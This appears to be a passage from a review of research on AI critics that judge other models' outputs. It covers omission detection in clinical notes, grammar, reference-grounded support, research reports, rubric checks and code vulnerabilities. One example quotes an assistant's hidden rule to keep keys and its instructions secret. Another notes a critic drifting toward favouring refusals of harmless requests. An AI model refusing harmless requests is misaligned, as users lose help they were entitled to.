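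On single notes, the yes/no critics that checked completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the clean ones. The critic with the best paired discrimination flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.51. A different threshold would not fix these designs. For all eight, the chance that the critic rated a random note with an omission worse than a random clean one (counting ties as half) was between 0.50 and 0.58.

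The result for commissions has some outside support from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians have labelled the errors, all of them substitutions of wrong content. On 300 of these texts, the best design reached a paired discrimination of 0.83 and caught 51.3% of the errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. The study has no comparable outside test for omissions.

### Remedies that only moved the threshold

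The table shows three remedies. Adding completeness to the criteria raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.04 to 0.08, but it increased false alarms as well as detections. Asking for scores instead of yes/no answers raised discrimination by 0.04 to 0.07, and the critic flagged both faulty and clean notes less often. Asking eight times raised discrimination by 0.01 to 0.05.

Changing the prompt's wording made a small difference. The prompt for Composo's own critic contained the line "Omissions are NOT errors". When this line was deleted, detection fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The false alarm rate on clean notes stayed at 12.1% under all three wordings, but the critic's paired discrimination on omissions only reached 0.556.

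Fox and colleagues then used a program called GEPA to search for a better prompt. GEPA runs a prompt on training examples, has a second model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that score better. In the main search, the second model learned from 45 consultations, GEPA used another 20 to choose which rewrites to keep, and 47 more were held out until the end. The winning prompt for a whole-note critic improved paired discrimination by 7.3 points on the 20 consultations and by 0.4 points on the 47 held-out ones. The 0.4-point gain is far smaller than the ordinary variation between runs of the same prompt.

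A prompt from an earlier search told the critic to list the transcript's important facts and then check the note for each. This prompt did badly on new notes, flagging 23.0% of notes with an omission and 21.9% of clean ones. However, the critic had to answer without reasoning first, so it could hardly have followed the instruction.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

What helped was to turn "Is anything missing?" into a series of questions about whether particular facts are present. Fox and colleagues call one version the enumerate-then-check pipeline. It works as follows:

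1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts (about 39 per consultation).
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The critic receives the note and the list, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A second model looks again for any fact marked absent, and must quote the note to overturn the verdict.
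5. The program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The other version uses the same single prompt as the earlier search but now gives GPT-5.4 a large reasoning budget. The critic lists and checks the facts in one call and returns a score out of ten. The researchers flag a note if at least two of three runs score it below ten.

| | Best general design | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
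| Notes with an omission flagged | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Critical omissions flagged | not given | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Paired discrimination, commissions | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

These are clear improvements, but the pipeline still misses three quarters of all omissions, and the single prompt misses nearly two thirds. Even among critical omissions, the pipeline misses 60% and the single prompt 41%. A clinician could not rely on either check to confirm that a note is complete.

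The pipeline also names the missing fact, such as the clindamycin allergy, whereas the single prompt bases its flag on a number. The pipeline costs $0.45 per note. One run of the prompt costs $0.046, and the three runs behind its 36.9% would cost about $0.14. The pipeline is poor at detecting commissions, or invented facts, because it only checks whether the transcript's facts are in the note. Anyone using it would need a second critic for added content.

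Much of the pipeline's success depends on how it combines its verdicts. If it averages the verdicts on 38 facts, one missing fact barely changes the average. On the 47 held-out consultations, clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. A threshold on this average caught 7.6% of omissions at a 2.1% false-alarm rate. Flagging a note if any critical fact was absent caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

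The opposite mistake is to flag a note for any absent fact. A simple recipe that did this with a long checklist, about 62 facts per consultation, flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because good notes leave many facts out. When the pipeline flagged notes for missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but false alarms rose from 2.7% to 35.7%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, at about 0.62. Someone therefore has to decide which omissions matter before targeted questions become useful.

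The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, which could make the rates look better than they are. This seems not to have mattered much for the pipeline, whose rule caught 27.8% of the 162 omissions that were not used to choose it.

A more serious worry is that the test is circular, because the researchers built the faulty notes by listing facts from transcripts, and the pipeline uses the same method and the same model to find the faults. Their best answer is the simple 62-fact recipe, which had its own prompts and used GPT-5.4 to list the facts. Its flagging rule was useless, but its underlying scores gave a paired discrimination of 0.80 on the held-out omissions, about the same as the pipeline's. The advantage therefore does not depend on one model's way of listing facts, but nobody outside the group has yet labelled a set of omissions to test it on.

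### The list, the closed questions and time to reason

The pipeline gives the critic a list of facts and asks for a separate verdict on each. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fox and colleagues gave the general critic the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score. On the 131 held-out omissions, paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline, which had no severity grades but gave separate verdicts on a similar list, reached 0.786.

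The list accounts for about 30% of the improvement and the closed questions for the rest. This split is rough because the critic with the list was run only once, and the critic without it ranged from 0.508 to 0.603 over three runs. Still, the gain from the closed questions is large compared with that variation. Even with the list in its prompt, the general critic gave only four different scores across 198 notes.

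In the previous section's model, the list supplies the defect that the critic would not have generated. But the critic can still overlook it if it only has to give a single score. Requiring an answer of "present" or "absent" for each fact makes the critic check for the allergy.

Perhaps the pipeline wins simply because it uses more computation. To test this, the researchers reran several prompts with a large reasoning budget.

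| Critic | No reasoning | Large reasoning budget |
|---|---|---|
| General question about support and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written prompt about omissions, with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Single prompt that says to list and check | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not tested |

The figures are paired discrimination on the same held-out omissions. Reasoning closed about half the gap between the general question and separate verdicts, so computation matters, but the best critic that gave one overall score was still 0.09 below separate verdicts. Reasoning also improved discrimination on commissions, so the difference between omissions and commissions did not shrink.

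The table weakens one of the study's claims. Fox and colleagues present the pipeline and the single prompt as independent discoveries of the same remedy. With the same reasoning budget, however, the general question discriminated just as well as the prompt to list and check (0.670 and 0.669). The single prompt had a usable flagging rule because it gave almost every clean note exactly ten. The researchers did not test whether the general question would do the same with that reasoning budget, so the evidence for enumerate-then-check comes mainly from the pipeline.

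### A second model does better with the general question

The near-chance results came from GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reasoning they could reduce but not switch off. Commissions were again much easier to detect than omissions. When Gemini scored support and completeness in one call, paired discrimination was 0.961 for commissions and 0.683 for omissions.

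But Gemini's performance on single notes was well above chance. At the original threshold, it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of clean notes. When every note scoring below ten was flagged, those figures rose to 44.9% and 9.6%, a balanced accuracy of 0.68. That is higher than either targeted method achieved with GPT-5.4. The researchers warn that this threshold works only because Gemini gave most clean notes exactly ten, and that it may fail elsewhere. The single prompt's rule has the same weakness.

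Separate questions still helped Gemini, though by less. On the held-out notes, the pipeline with Gemini as the checker caught 22.1% of omissions, while Gemini caught 16.5% when asked the general question, both at a 2.1% false-alarm rate. Separate questions also raised paired discrimination from 0.668 to 0.824. General questions about omissions therefore seem to do better than a coin flip sometimes, and how well they do depends on the model and on how much it can reason.

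According to Fox and colleagues, other clinical studies have had mixed results. DeLucia and colleagues (2026) found that critics judging the completeness of medical chatbots' answers did little better than chance, and that changing the prompt mostly shifted the threshold. Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) found that a critic responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications. Hussain and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in mental-health conversations, but they used a different task and a measure that depends on how common each error is.

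### A physician's verdict and real notes

A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best general critic disagreed, without knowing which critic had produced which assessment or whether anyone had edited the notes. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. In six of them, including the note with the missing clindamycin allergy, the pipeline had identified the fact that the researchers removed, and the general critic had flagged nothing.

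The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker evidence than it appears. The physician was the lead author. The question was always about one particular fact, and in two cases the general critic might have been reacting to a different fault, so only eight cases clearly favor the pipeline. The ten cases were also selected disagreements, so they can't show how often the pipeline is right overall.

The same physician later graded ten absent facts that the pipeline had rated critical. Without seeing the pipeline's grade, the physician rated only one critical. After reading the pipeline's reasons, the physician rated six critical, and all ten were at least important enough to weaken the record. The pipeline therefore tends to flag facts worth recording, but may overrate their importance.

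The researchers also ran three critics on notes written by commercial scribes. An earlier audit by a panel of models had confirmed at least one omission in 87 of the notes and found nothing wrong in another 174.

| Critic | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged (of 87) | Notes with no known fault flagged (of 174) |
|---|---|---|
| Best general design | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
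| Single prompt, flag below ten | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, flag below eight | 32.2% | 5.2% |

The original thresholds did not carry over to real notes, which leave out more than the constructed ones do. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 absent facts per note, up from 1.1. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed, so the figures in the right-hand column are upper limits.

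With a lower threshold, the single prompt caught about as many faulty notes as the general critic, with about half the false alarms. The researchers chose this threshold on the same notes, which favours the single prompt, and they did not reset the pipeline's rule. The advantage over a general question therefore looks smaller on these notes than on the constructed pairs. The general critic may also have got credit for finding other errors, since the 87 notes contain 284 confirmed faults of all kinds.

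The pipeline's flags are easier to check because they name a fact. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes, and 34 of those flags named the omission that the audit had confirmed, judging by overlap in wording.

### When the fact survives somewhere else

No method reliably flagged notes that had lost the main statement of a fact but still contained a restatement of it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57. The single prompt flagged four, or 7.0%, which is close to its false-alarm rate on clean notes. In one case, the examination section read as normal, but the doctor's overall impression still relied on an abnormal finding that had been removed from that section.

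The omission can still matter, even though a reader of the whole note can often find the fact elsewhere. In 55 of the 61 such pairs that the researchers built, including a few outside the main test, the restatement was under a different heading from the original. For example, a clinician who looked only at the allergy list would miss an allergy that appears only in the plan.

The targeted question itself is part of the problem. For these notes, the answer to "Does the note contain this fact?" is yes, and under the simpler pipeline's instructions, a fact in an unexpected section explicitly counts as present. A better question would be whether the allergy list contains clindamycin. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section separately for this reason, but have not tested it. With Gemini as the checker, the pipeline's underlying scores distinguished these notes from their twins somewhat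 better than chance (0.636), but its flagging rule still flagged none of them.

### Missing lines in poems and code

Models also have difficulty with omissions outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two versions.

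The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 0.71. It scored 0.95 on numbers and 0.87 on poems, but 0.31 on code. The models tested are all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what current models can do.

For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them. Three models scored about 0.995 at finding insertions in poems and at least 0.86 in code. They scored 0.30 to 0.74 on lines missing from poems and 0.29 to 0.36 on lines missing from code. But the inserted lines came from the Harry Potter books, so they stand out in a poem or a program even without the original. The planted commissions in the clinical notes are a fairer test because they look like ordinary medical statements.

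In the most informative experiment, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever a line had been removed. Average scores rose from 0.67 to 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 0.36 to 0.52 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.40 to 0.62 for Llama 4 Maverick. They suggest that the marker helped because it gave attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier parts of a text, words to pick out where there had been only a gap.

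That may be right, but the experiment does not prove it, since a marker would help almost any reader by showing where to look. Markers also can't be used in a clinic, because anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission. A list of facts from the transcript serves a similar purpose without requiring that knowledge.

Fewer omissions made the task harder. Fu and colleagues think consecutive missing lines are easier to reproduce than isolated ones, because the model can keep copying until it reaches a line that is still there. If the same holds for clinical notes, a missing allergy would be especially hard to detect when the rest of the note is complete.

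### Human reviewers

People miss omissions too, but may not find them harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers and rely on published studies instead. In one of these, by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the other errors.

Detection rates were higher in two other studies that Fox and colleagues cite. In Bedi and colleagues (2026), clinicians who could read the source document found 50.4% of omissions. In Shen and colleagues (2026), radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to notice because the sentence around them often stops making sense.

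The results for the two targeted methods, 24.6% and 36.9%, are in about the same range as the physicians' results in the first study. This does not show that the critics match physicians. Those physicians did a different task without the source document, and the comparison leaves out their false-alarm rates. A direct test would give clinicians the same transcripts and notes as the critics, including notes where a fact appears only under the wrong heading.

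## Aiming at one feature or splitting the verdict

In clinical notes, critics found more omissions when asked about particular facts than when asked a general question. Researchers have run similar tests on grammar, factual answers, research reports and computer code, varying only what they ask the critic about the same outputs. Naming the right feature can help a great deal. Splitting one verdict into several smaller ones is less dependable, because the smaller verdicts may not cover the fault.

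### Stating the grammar rule first

"Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" is grammatical, but "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" is not. The word "ever" has to appear in a part of the sentence that a word like "only" or "not" governs. In the first sentence, "only" governs the whole statement, but in the second it applies just to Danielle.

Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet which of the two sentences was more acceptable. The model paraphrased both, identified "only" and "ever" in each, labelled both grammatical and chose the second as clearer. The researchers suspect that paraphrasing hid the position of "only", which is the sole difference between the sentences. They also saw other models lose other constructions when paraphrasing in the same way.

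In their remedy, a strong model first explains the relevant rule in about 250 words, without example sentences. The critic reads this explanation and then chooses between the two sentences. The English test covered 20 constructions that had been difficult for GPT-4o, with 50 pairs of sentences for each. The table gives the share of correct choices when OpenAI's o1 wrote the explanations.

| What the critic received | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
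|---|---|---|
| The two sentences | 78.0% | 79.8% |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 84.9% | 80.3% |
| The relevant rule | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| The relevant rule and the instruction to reason | 92.7% | 95.2% |

On constructions like the popsicle pair, the rule raised Sonnet's score from 75.7% to 99.3%. The largest change was on a kind of Chinese question where one word rules out another. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 18.7% of the time without the rule, far worse than guessing, and 100% of the time with it. Reasoning step by step without the rule did not help.

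Two controls show that the content of the explanation matters. When the researchers gave GPT-4o an explanation of an unrelated construction, it scored 75.8% in English. When they gave it the explanations of all the constructions, it scored only slightly higher, at 77.8%, although the prompt now included the right rule. Similarly, a critic asked a general question may have learned every rule and still not apply the relevant one.

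A rule could also lower scores. On sentences that leave out repeated words, an explanation written by o1 raised Sonnet's score from 81% to 98%, but one Sonnet wrote itself lowered it to 77%, and to 62% when Sonnet also reasoned step by step. Explanations also lowered smaller models' scores on Chinese classifiers, the counting words that go with particular nouns. Choosing the right classifier depends mostly on vocabulary, which a general rule cannot supply. In terms of the earlier calculation, a rule raises the chance that the critic considers the defect, but not always the chance that it judges the defect correctly.

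These critics always chose between a good sentence and a bad one, so the experiment couldn't measure how often they would wrongly flag a good sentence. Scheinberg and colleagues used pairs partly because models shown a single sentence tended to approve it. They also knew which construction each pair tested, which a critic in ordinary use would have to work out. Rules may not be the only way to direct a critic's attention. In English, three labelled pairs worked slightly better than o1's rules for the two large models, but much worse for the smaller ones.

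### Adding a sentence, or a page

A weaker way to narrow a question is to name a quality, such as sound reasoning, rather than a defect. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions, each with one right response and three worse ones. Both work at Composo, the evaluation company behind the study of clinical notes. Their critic scored each response from one to ten and succeeded only if the right response scored higher than the other three. The generic prompt covered qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The other prompt added one sentence suited to the type of question. For mathematics, this was an instruction to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the answer accurate.

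With GPT-5.4 and no reasoning, the extra sentence raised the success rate from 71.7% to 74.7%. The rate rose by 12 points on mathematics and 3.3 on safety, while the changes for factual accuracy and relevance were within the noise. On questions with explicit formatting constraints, it went from 34.0% to 32.1%, even though the extra sentence told the critic to check every constraint. That sentence did not list the constraints, so the critic still had to find them.

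The share of questions with a tie for the top score fell from 20.4% to 17.4%. Accuracy rose by as much, so the extra sentence may have helped largely by breaking ties. Averaging eight scores per response helped far more, raising success to 81.5%. Adding the sentence then raised it another 2.1 points.

Longer instructions can change a critic's errors without making it more accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models on marking answers to 600 difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. The models were given the correct answer each time, so they only had to compare. The prompts ranged from a minimal instruction to a version that added detailed rules, a procedure and worked examples. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and prompt length changed it by about 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

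But wrong answers that the critic passed fell from 81.3% of its errors with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. A critic at the average accuracy makes about 21 errors. With the shortest prompt, it would pass about 17 wrong answers and reject four right ones, and with the longest, the two kinds of error would be almost equal in number. This resembles the result on the clinical notes, where rewording the general question mostly moved the threshold.

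The accuracy figures are less reliable than the shift in errors. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the verdict that nearly all the critics gave as the truth, so a mistake shared by nearly all of them would count as correct. A better prompt also has little room to help when the critics already have the true answer. On a different task, in which models rated how toxic a sentence was, longer prompts brought their ratings closer to human ones, but mainly on a scale from −3 to 3 that the models had misused when given only a short prompt.

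### Breaking up the answer or the reference

A popular way to make a critic more careful is to have it split an answer into claims and check each one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the result depends on which text the critic splits. The critic received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to judge whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. Candidates that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported.

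Zhang compared four designs, each using a single call to the model:

- Candidate-side: list the claims in the candidate and look for each one in the reference.
- Holistic: judge the candidate as a whole for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without splitting it.
- Reference-side: list the claims in the reference and look for each one in the candidate.
- Two-way: do both kinds of splitting.

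One of Zhang's examples shows why the direction matters. The question is about the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, and the reference covers both its passage by Congress and its ratification. The candidate gives only the ratification date, December 6, 1865. If the critic splits the candidate, it finds one claim, confirms that the reference supports it, and misses the omission. Splitting the reference instead lets the critic find that the candidate leaves out the passage by Congress.

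The main test of this used ASQA, a collection of questions that have several readings, each with its own answer. For each of 200 questions, Zhang made a complete candidate by copying the reference exactly and an incomplete one by using the answers to only half of the readings. The table shows how often each design classified the incomplete candidates as partly supported.

| Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
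|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate-side | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Holistic | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Two-way | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| Reference-side | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

All the designs accepted at least 94% of the complete candidates. Across complete and incomplete candidates, candidate-side accuracy was 7 to 16 points below holistic accuracy, and reference-side accuracy was 12 to 21 points above it. The reference-side design used about 28% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than the holistic one. Splitting the candidate into claims can therefore make a critic less accurate than asking it a general question, because the split directs the critic to claims that are present and away from those that are missing. The successful pipeline for clinical notes split the transcript, which serves as the reference.

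Zhang tested whether the gap arose because the holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main candidate-side prompt did not. On 50 candidates, Opus 4.6 still scored only 78% with a candidate-side prompt rewritten to ask for completeness, against 88% to 94% with three versions of the holistic prompt. In another check, Zhang kept the holistic instructions but had the critic fill in the candidate-side form, which has fields for the answer's claims. Accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1, nearly as low as with the candidate-side instructions. These samples are small, but the results suggest that the form a critic fills in can affect its verdict as much as its instructions do.

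The holistic critic is sometimes good at detecting omissions. It scored above 99% with all three models on QAMPARI, where each answer is a list of names or other items and the incomplete candidate is easy to spot because it has only half of them. Smaller gaps are harder to detect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* by showing critics a sound answer beside one with a subtle planted fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of seven critics overall, chose the sound answer in 80.8% of pairs with an invented fact but only 36.7% of pairs with an omitted qualification. Guessing would get 50%, which is just inside the confidence interval for the 30 omission pairs.

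Zhang also tested answers containing common misconceptions, which contradict the reference. On these, candidate-side splitting did slightly better than the holistic prompt, with a statistically significant difference for two of four models, and reference-side splitting did about as well. None of Zhang's constructed datasets included a complete answer with an invented claim added, a case where reference-side splitting should do badly, as the clinical pipeline did. The two-way design should catch both kinds of fault, but on ASQA it was less accurate than the reference-side design and cost more.

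### When an incomplete answer is good enough

Zhang then labelled 60 of the candidates by hand, using a looser standard. Ten were incomplete ASQA answers, and Zhang accepted nine of these, including the bare ratification date, as fully supported because what they stated was correct.

| Correct verdicts out of 60 | Candidate-side | Holistic | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original labels | 49 | 50 | 56 |
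| GPT-4.1, Zhang's labels | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, original labels | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, Zhang's labels | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The order reverses because the critic that is best at noticing omissions now loses a point each time it reports one. Opus 4.6 also did best with the candidate-side design under the new labels and worst with the reference-side one. The candidate-side and holistic scores differ by only one or two answers, and Zhang was the only annotator and may have seen the critics' verdicts. These limits mean the exercise can't establish which standard most people would use. It still shows that someone has to choose a standard before comparing critics, much as the clinical pipeline needed a rule about which missing facts were critical.

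Exact copies of the reference are also an unusually easy test of false alarms. When Zhang had models write their own answers to 50 ASQA questions, the reference-side critic accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers. This doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody had checked the answers against the reference and some were incomplete. But a repair loop using this critic would send most of these answers back for revision.

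### Splitting by place and by criterion

A long output can also be split by location. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research agents, programs in which a language model searches for information over many steps and then writes a report with citations. The researchers copied finished reports and records of agents at work, and planted one fault in each copy. A critic succeeded if it scored the original strictly higher than the copy.

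Ties count as failures under this rule, so a critic that gives everything the same score gets 0%, and 50% is not the chance level. Qwen3-32B scored 0% when it read whole records of an agent's reasoning, and 21% to 34%, depending on the prompt, when it judged the steps separately. In the same comparison, using a rubric (a list of criteria to score separately), GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%.

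For finished reports, the researchers varied both the amount of text judged at once and the number of scores.

| How the critic judged the report | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report, one overall score | 32.0% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Whole report, a score for each criterion | 38.0% | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| By passage, one overall score | 34.8% | 23.2% | 37.6% |
| By passage, a score for each criterion | 55.3% | 56.9% | 45.5% |

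For GPT-5.4, neither kind of splitting did much alone, but together they added 23 points. One plausible reason is that a critic can miss a weak citation if it is given the criterion but has to search a whole report, or if it is given the right passage but no particular criterion. Some of the gain may also just come from having fewer ties. An average of several scores can take more values than a single score, so it produces fewer ties even if the critic judges the report no better.

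Separate criteria did not help in the same way when the critic judged an agent's reasoning step by step. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini barely changed, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 34.3% to 21.4%. The researchers think weaker critics struggle to follow a long record while keeping several scores consistent.

With GPT-5.4 and Gemini, local judging was better than judging the whole at finding omitted evidence, poor expression and steps where the agent stopped making progress, but worse at finding reports that drifted off topic and agents that reflected only superficially on their work. A report can answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked without any single passage looking wrong. The paper is not entirely consistent about this, since its introduction says that fine-grained judging helps most with structural failures that span several stages.

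Even with the verdict split, the critics preferred the original in little more than half the cases. *Time to REFLECT* does not measure how often a critic would flag a sound report. With so many separate judgements, false alarms could add up, as they do on a long checklist.

### Questions drawn from a critic's own mistakes

If nobody knows what to ask a critic, it might be possible to derive the questions from its past errors. *SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) describes a system built at Apple that does this. A critic first chooses the better response in each of a set of pairs for which the researchers know the right choice. Wherever it chooses wrongly, the system has it write questions that might have led to the right choice. Each question has the form "If this condition holds, which response better satisfies this property?", and the critic can answer A, B or "not applicable". The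 system groups similar questions into 25 clusters, selects the clusters relevant to each new pair, and takes a majority vote over the answers.

On 1,000 new pairs, this did no better than asking the critic to reason and then choose.

| Critic | One overall choice | Vote over questions | Pairs with a tied vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
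| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

The accuracy figures exclude tied pairs. The loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash is not statistically significant, but the other two are. With ten questions per cluster, the system makes about 282 model calls per pair, although two questions per cluster were enough for the strongest critic.

The average combines large gains and large losses. On one set of requests that a model ought to refuse, the questions raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%. On a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, accuracy fell by about 27% of its original value, because the system applied safety questions where they did not belong. The questions seem to have made the critic favour refusals more strongly.

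Lee and colleagues also had Qwen2-VL-7B answer questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of its own. Its best score was 66.3% with either set of questions. Better questions did not help because Qwen2-VL-7B could not answer them well enough.

The clinical pipeline probably did better because its questions were based on the transcript being checked, so one of them could be about the specific allergy that was missing. Questions based on earlier mistakes can only cover a type of fault. The SESSE critics also started from a higher baseline, at least with the Gemini models, since a general comparison already gave the right answer most of the time.

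### Misapplying a specific requirement

Language models can answer even a precise question carelessly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,458 cases, each pairing a long output with one requirement and a human judgment of whether the output met it. The outputs were research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens and records of coding agents averaging 49,000.

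Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy on the reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest on the coding records, at 89.4%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, which the researchers set by reviewing the annotators' disagreements. Strong critics can therefore do about as well as trained people when the question is specific and clear. The researchers had removed requirements that were ambiguous or combined several conditions, so ordinary checklists may be harder. A specific question is also not enough to make a weak critic reliable. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6% on the reports, barely better than guessing.

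Peng and colleagues read the leading models' mistakes and found two main kinds. In partial satisfaction, the critic treats some of the evidence as if it met the whole requirement. In one example, a coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses, explaining that a strict rule forbids it. The requirement is that the assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The critic marked this requirement as satisfied because the assistant had kept the key secret, even though it had revealed the rule.

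In requirement expansion, the critic adds conditions that the requirement does not contain, such as particular wording or an explanation nobody requested, and so reports faults that do not exist. Partial satisfaction instead causes the critic to miss real faults.

The models made different kinds of errors. On coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more permissive, and Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. The three models' errors overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records, so most mistakes came more from the particular critic than from requirements that were hard for all three.

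Telling the critic to be strict did not reliably help. On a sample of the coding records, a strict prompt raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. Asking about several requirements in one call saved money, but with four or five requirements per call, every model did worse on the coding records, often by more than ten points. The effect on the shorter research reports was small and mixed. A checklist therefore seems to work best when each item gets its own call, at least for very long outputs.

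### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A critic can also reach the right verdict based on a fault that does not exist. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short program that removes an entry from a cache. The program frees the entry's memory and then tries to read the entry's name, an error called use-after-free. A model correctly classified the program as vulnerable but attributed the vulnerability to an earlier line. Because of an outdated comment, it wrongly treated a function called on that line as freeing the memory. Repairing that line would leave the real fault in place.

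To see how common this is, Hu and colleagues gave four models 64 functions with a use-after-free fault and the patched version of each. Two security experts read the models' explanations. The second column below follows from the accuracy and false-alarm rates the researchers report.

| Model | Faulty versions flagged | Faulty versions with the right type of fault named | Patched versions flagged | Pairs with both versions flagged |
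|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 69% | 16% | 49% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 56% | 13% | 38% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 64% | 13% | 46% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | about 66% | 3% | 74% | 58% |

GPT-5.5 flagged more than two thirds of the faulty functions but identified the type of fault in fewer than one in six. It must have flagged many of them for some reason other than the fault that the patch removed. The earlier calculation left out these lucky hits, which seem to outnumber the real detections here.

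The patched versions can be used to test whether a critic's verdict depended on the fault that the patch removed, without reading the critic's explanation. If the critic flags both versions of a function, its verdict probably did not depend on that fault. The test is imperfect because a patched function may contain another fault, and the models saw only part of each program.

Between 19% and 34% of the responses gave explanations that relied on claims nobody could verify from the code provided, such as how an unseen function behaves. Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge in 44% of its responses, often a known vulnerability with an official number, and 61% of those claims were wrong. In one case, it flagged both versions of a function and cited a real vulnerability of a different type.

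Li and colleagues automated this kind of check. They had planted the error in each pair of answers, so they could ask another model whether the critic's explanation named it. On a set of difficult pairs, the explanation supported 85.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct verdicts and 75.0% of GPT-4o-mini's, but GPT-4o-mini was right much less often. Sonnet gave both a correct verdict and a sound explanation on 76.9% of all pairs, compared with 20.3% for GPT-4o-mini. This combined rate is more useful for repair because the reviser needs both.

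The percentages for explanations are rough. GPT-4o-mini's confidence interval runs from 25% to 100%. The model that graded the explanations agreed with a human annotator on 110 of 120. In all ten disagreements, which were mostly about omissions, the human accepted an explanation that the model rejected, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

Hu and colleagues propose making the explanation easier to check. Their system requires the model to record each point where the program allocates, frees or uses memory, and what the model assumes about other functions. Ordinary software checks most of this record against the code, and a language model checks the parts that need interpretation. In the cache example, the record would include the claim that the earlier function frees the cache entry, and the checker could look for that operation in the function's code.

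## Changing what the critic sees and whose work it judges

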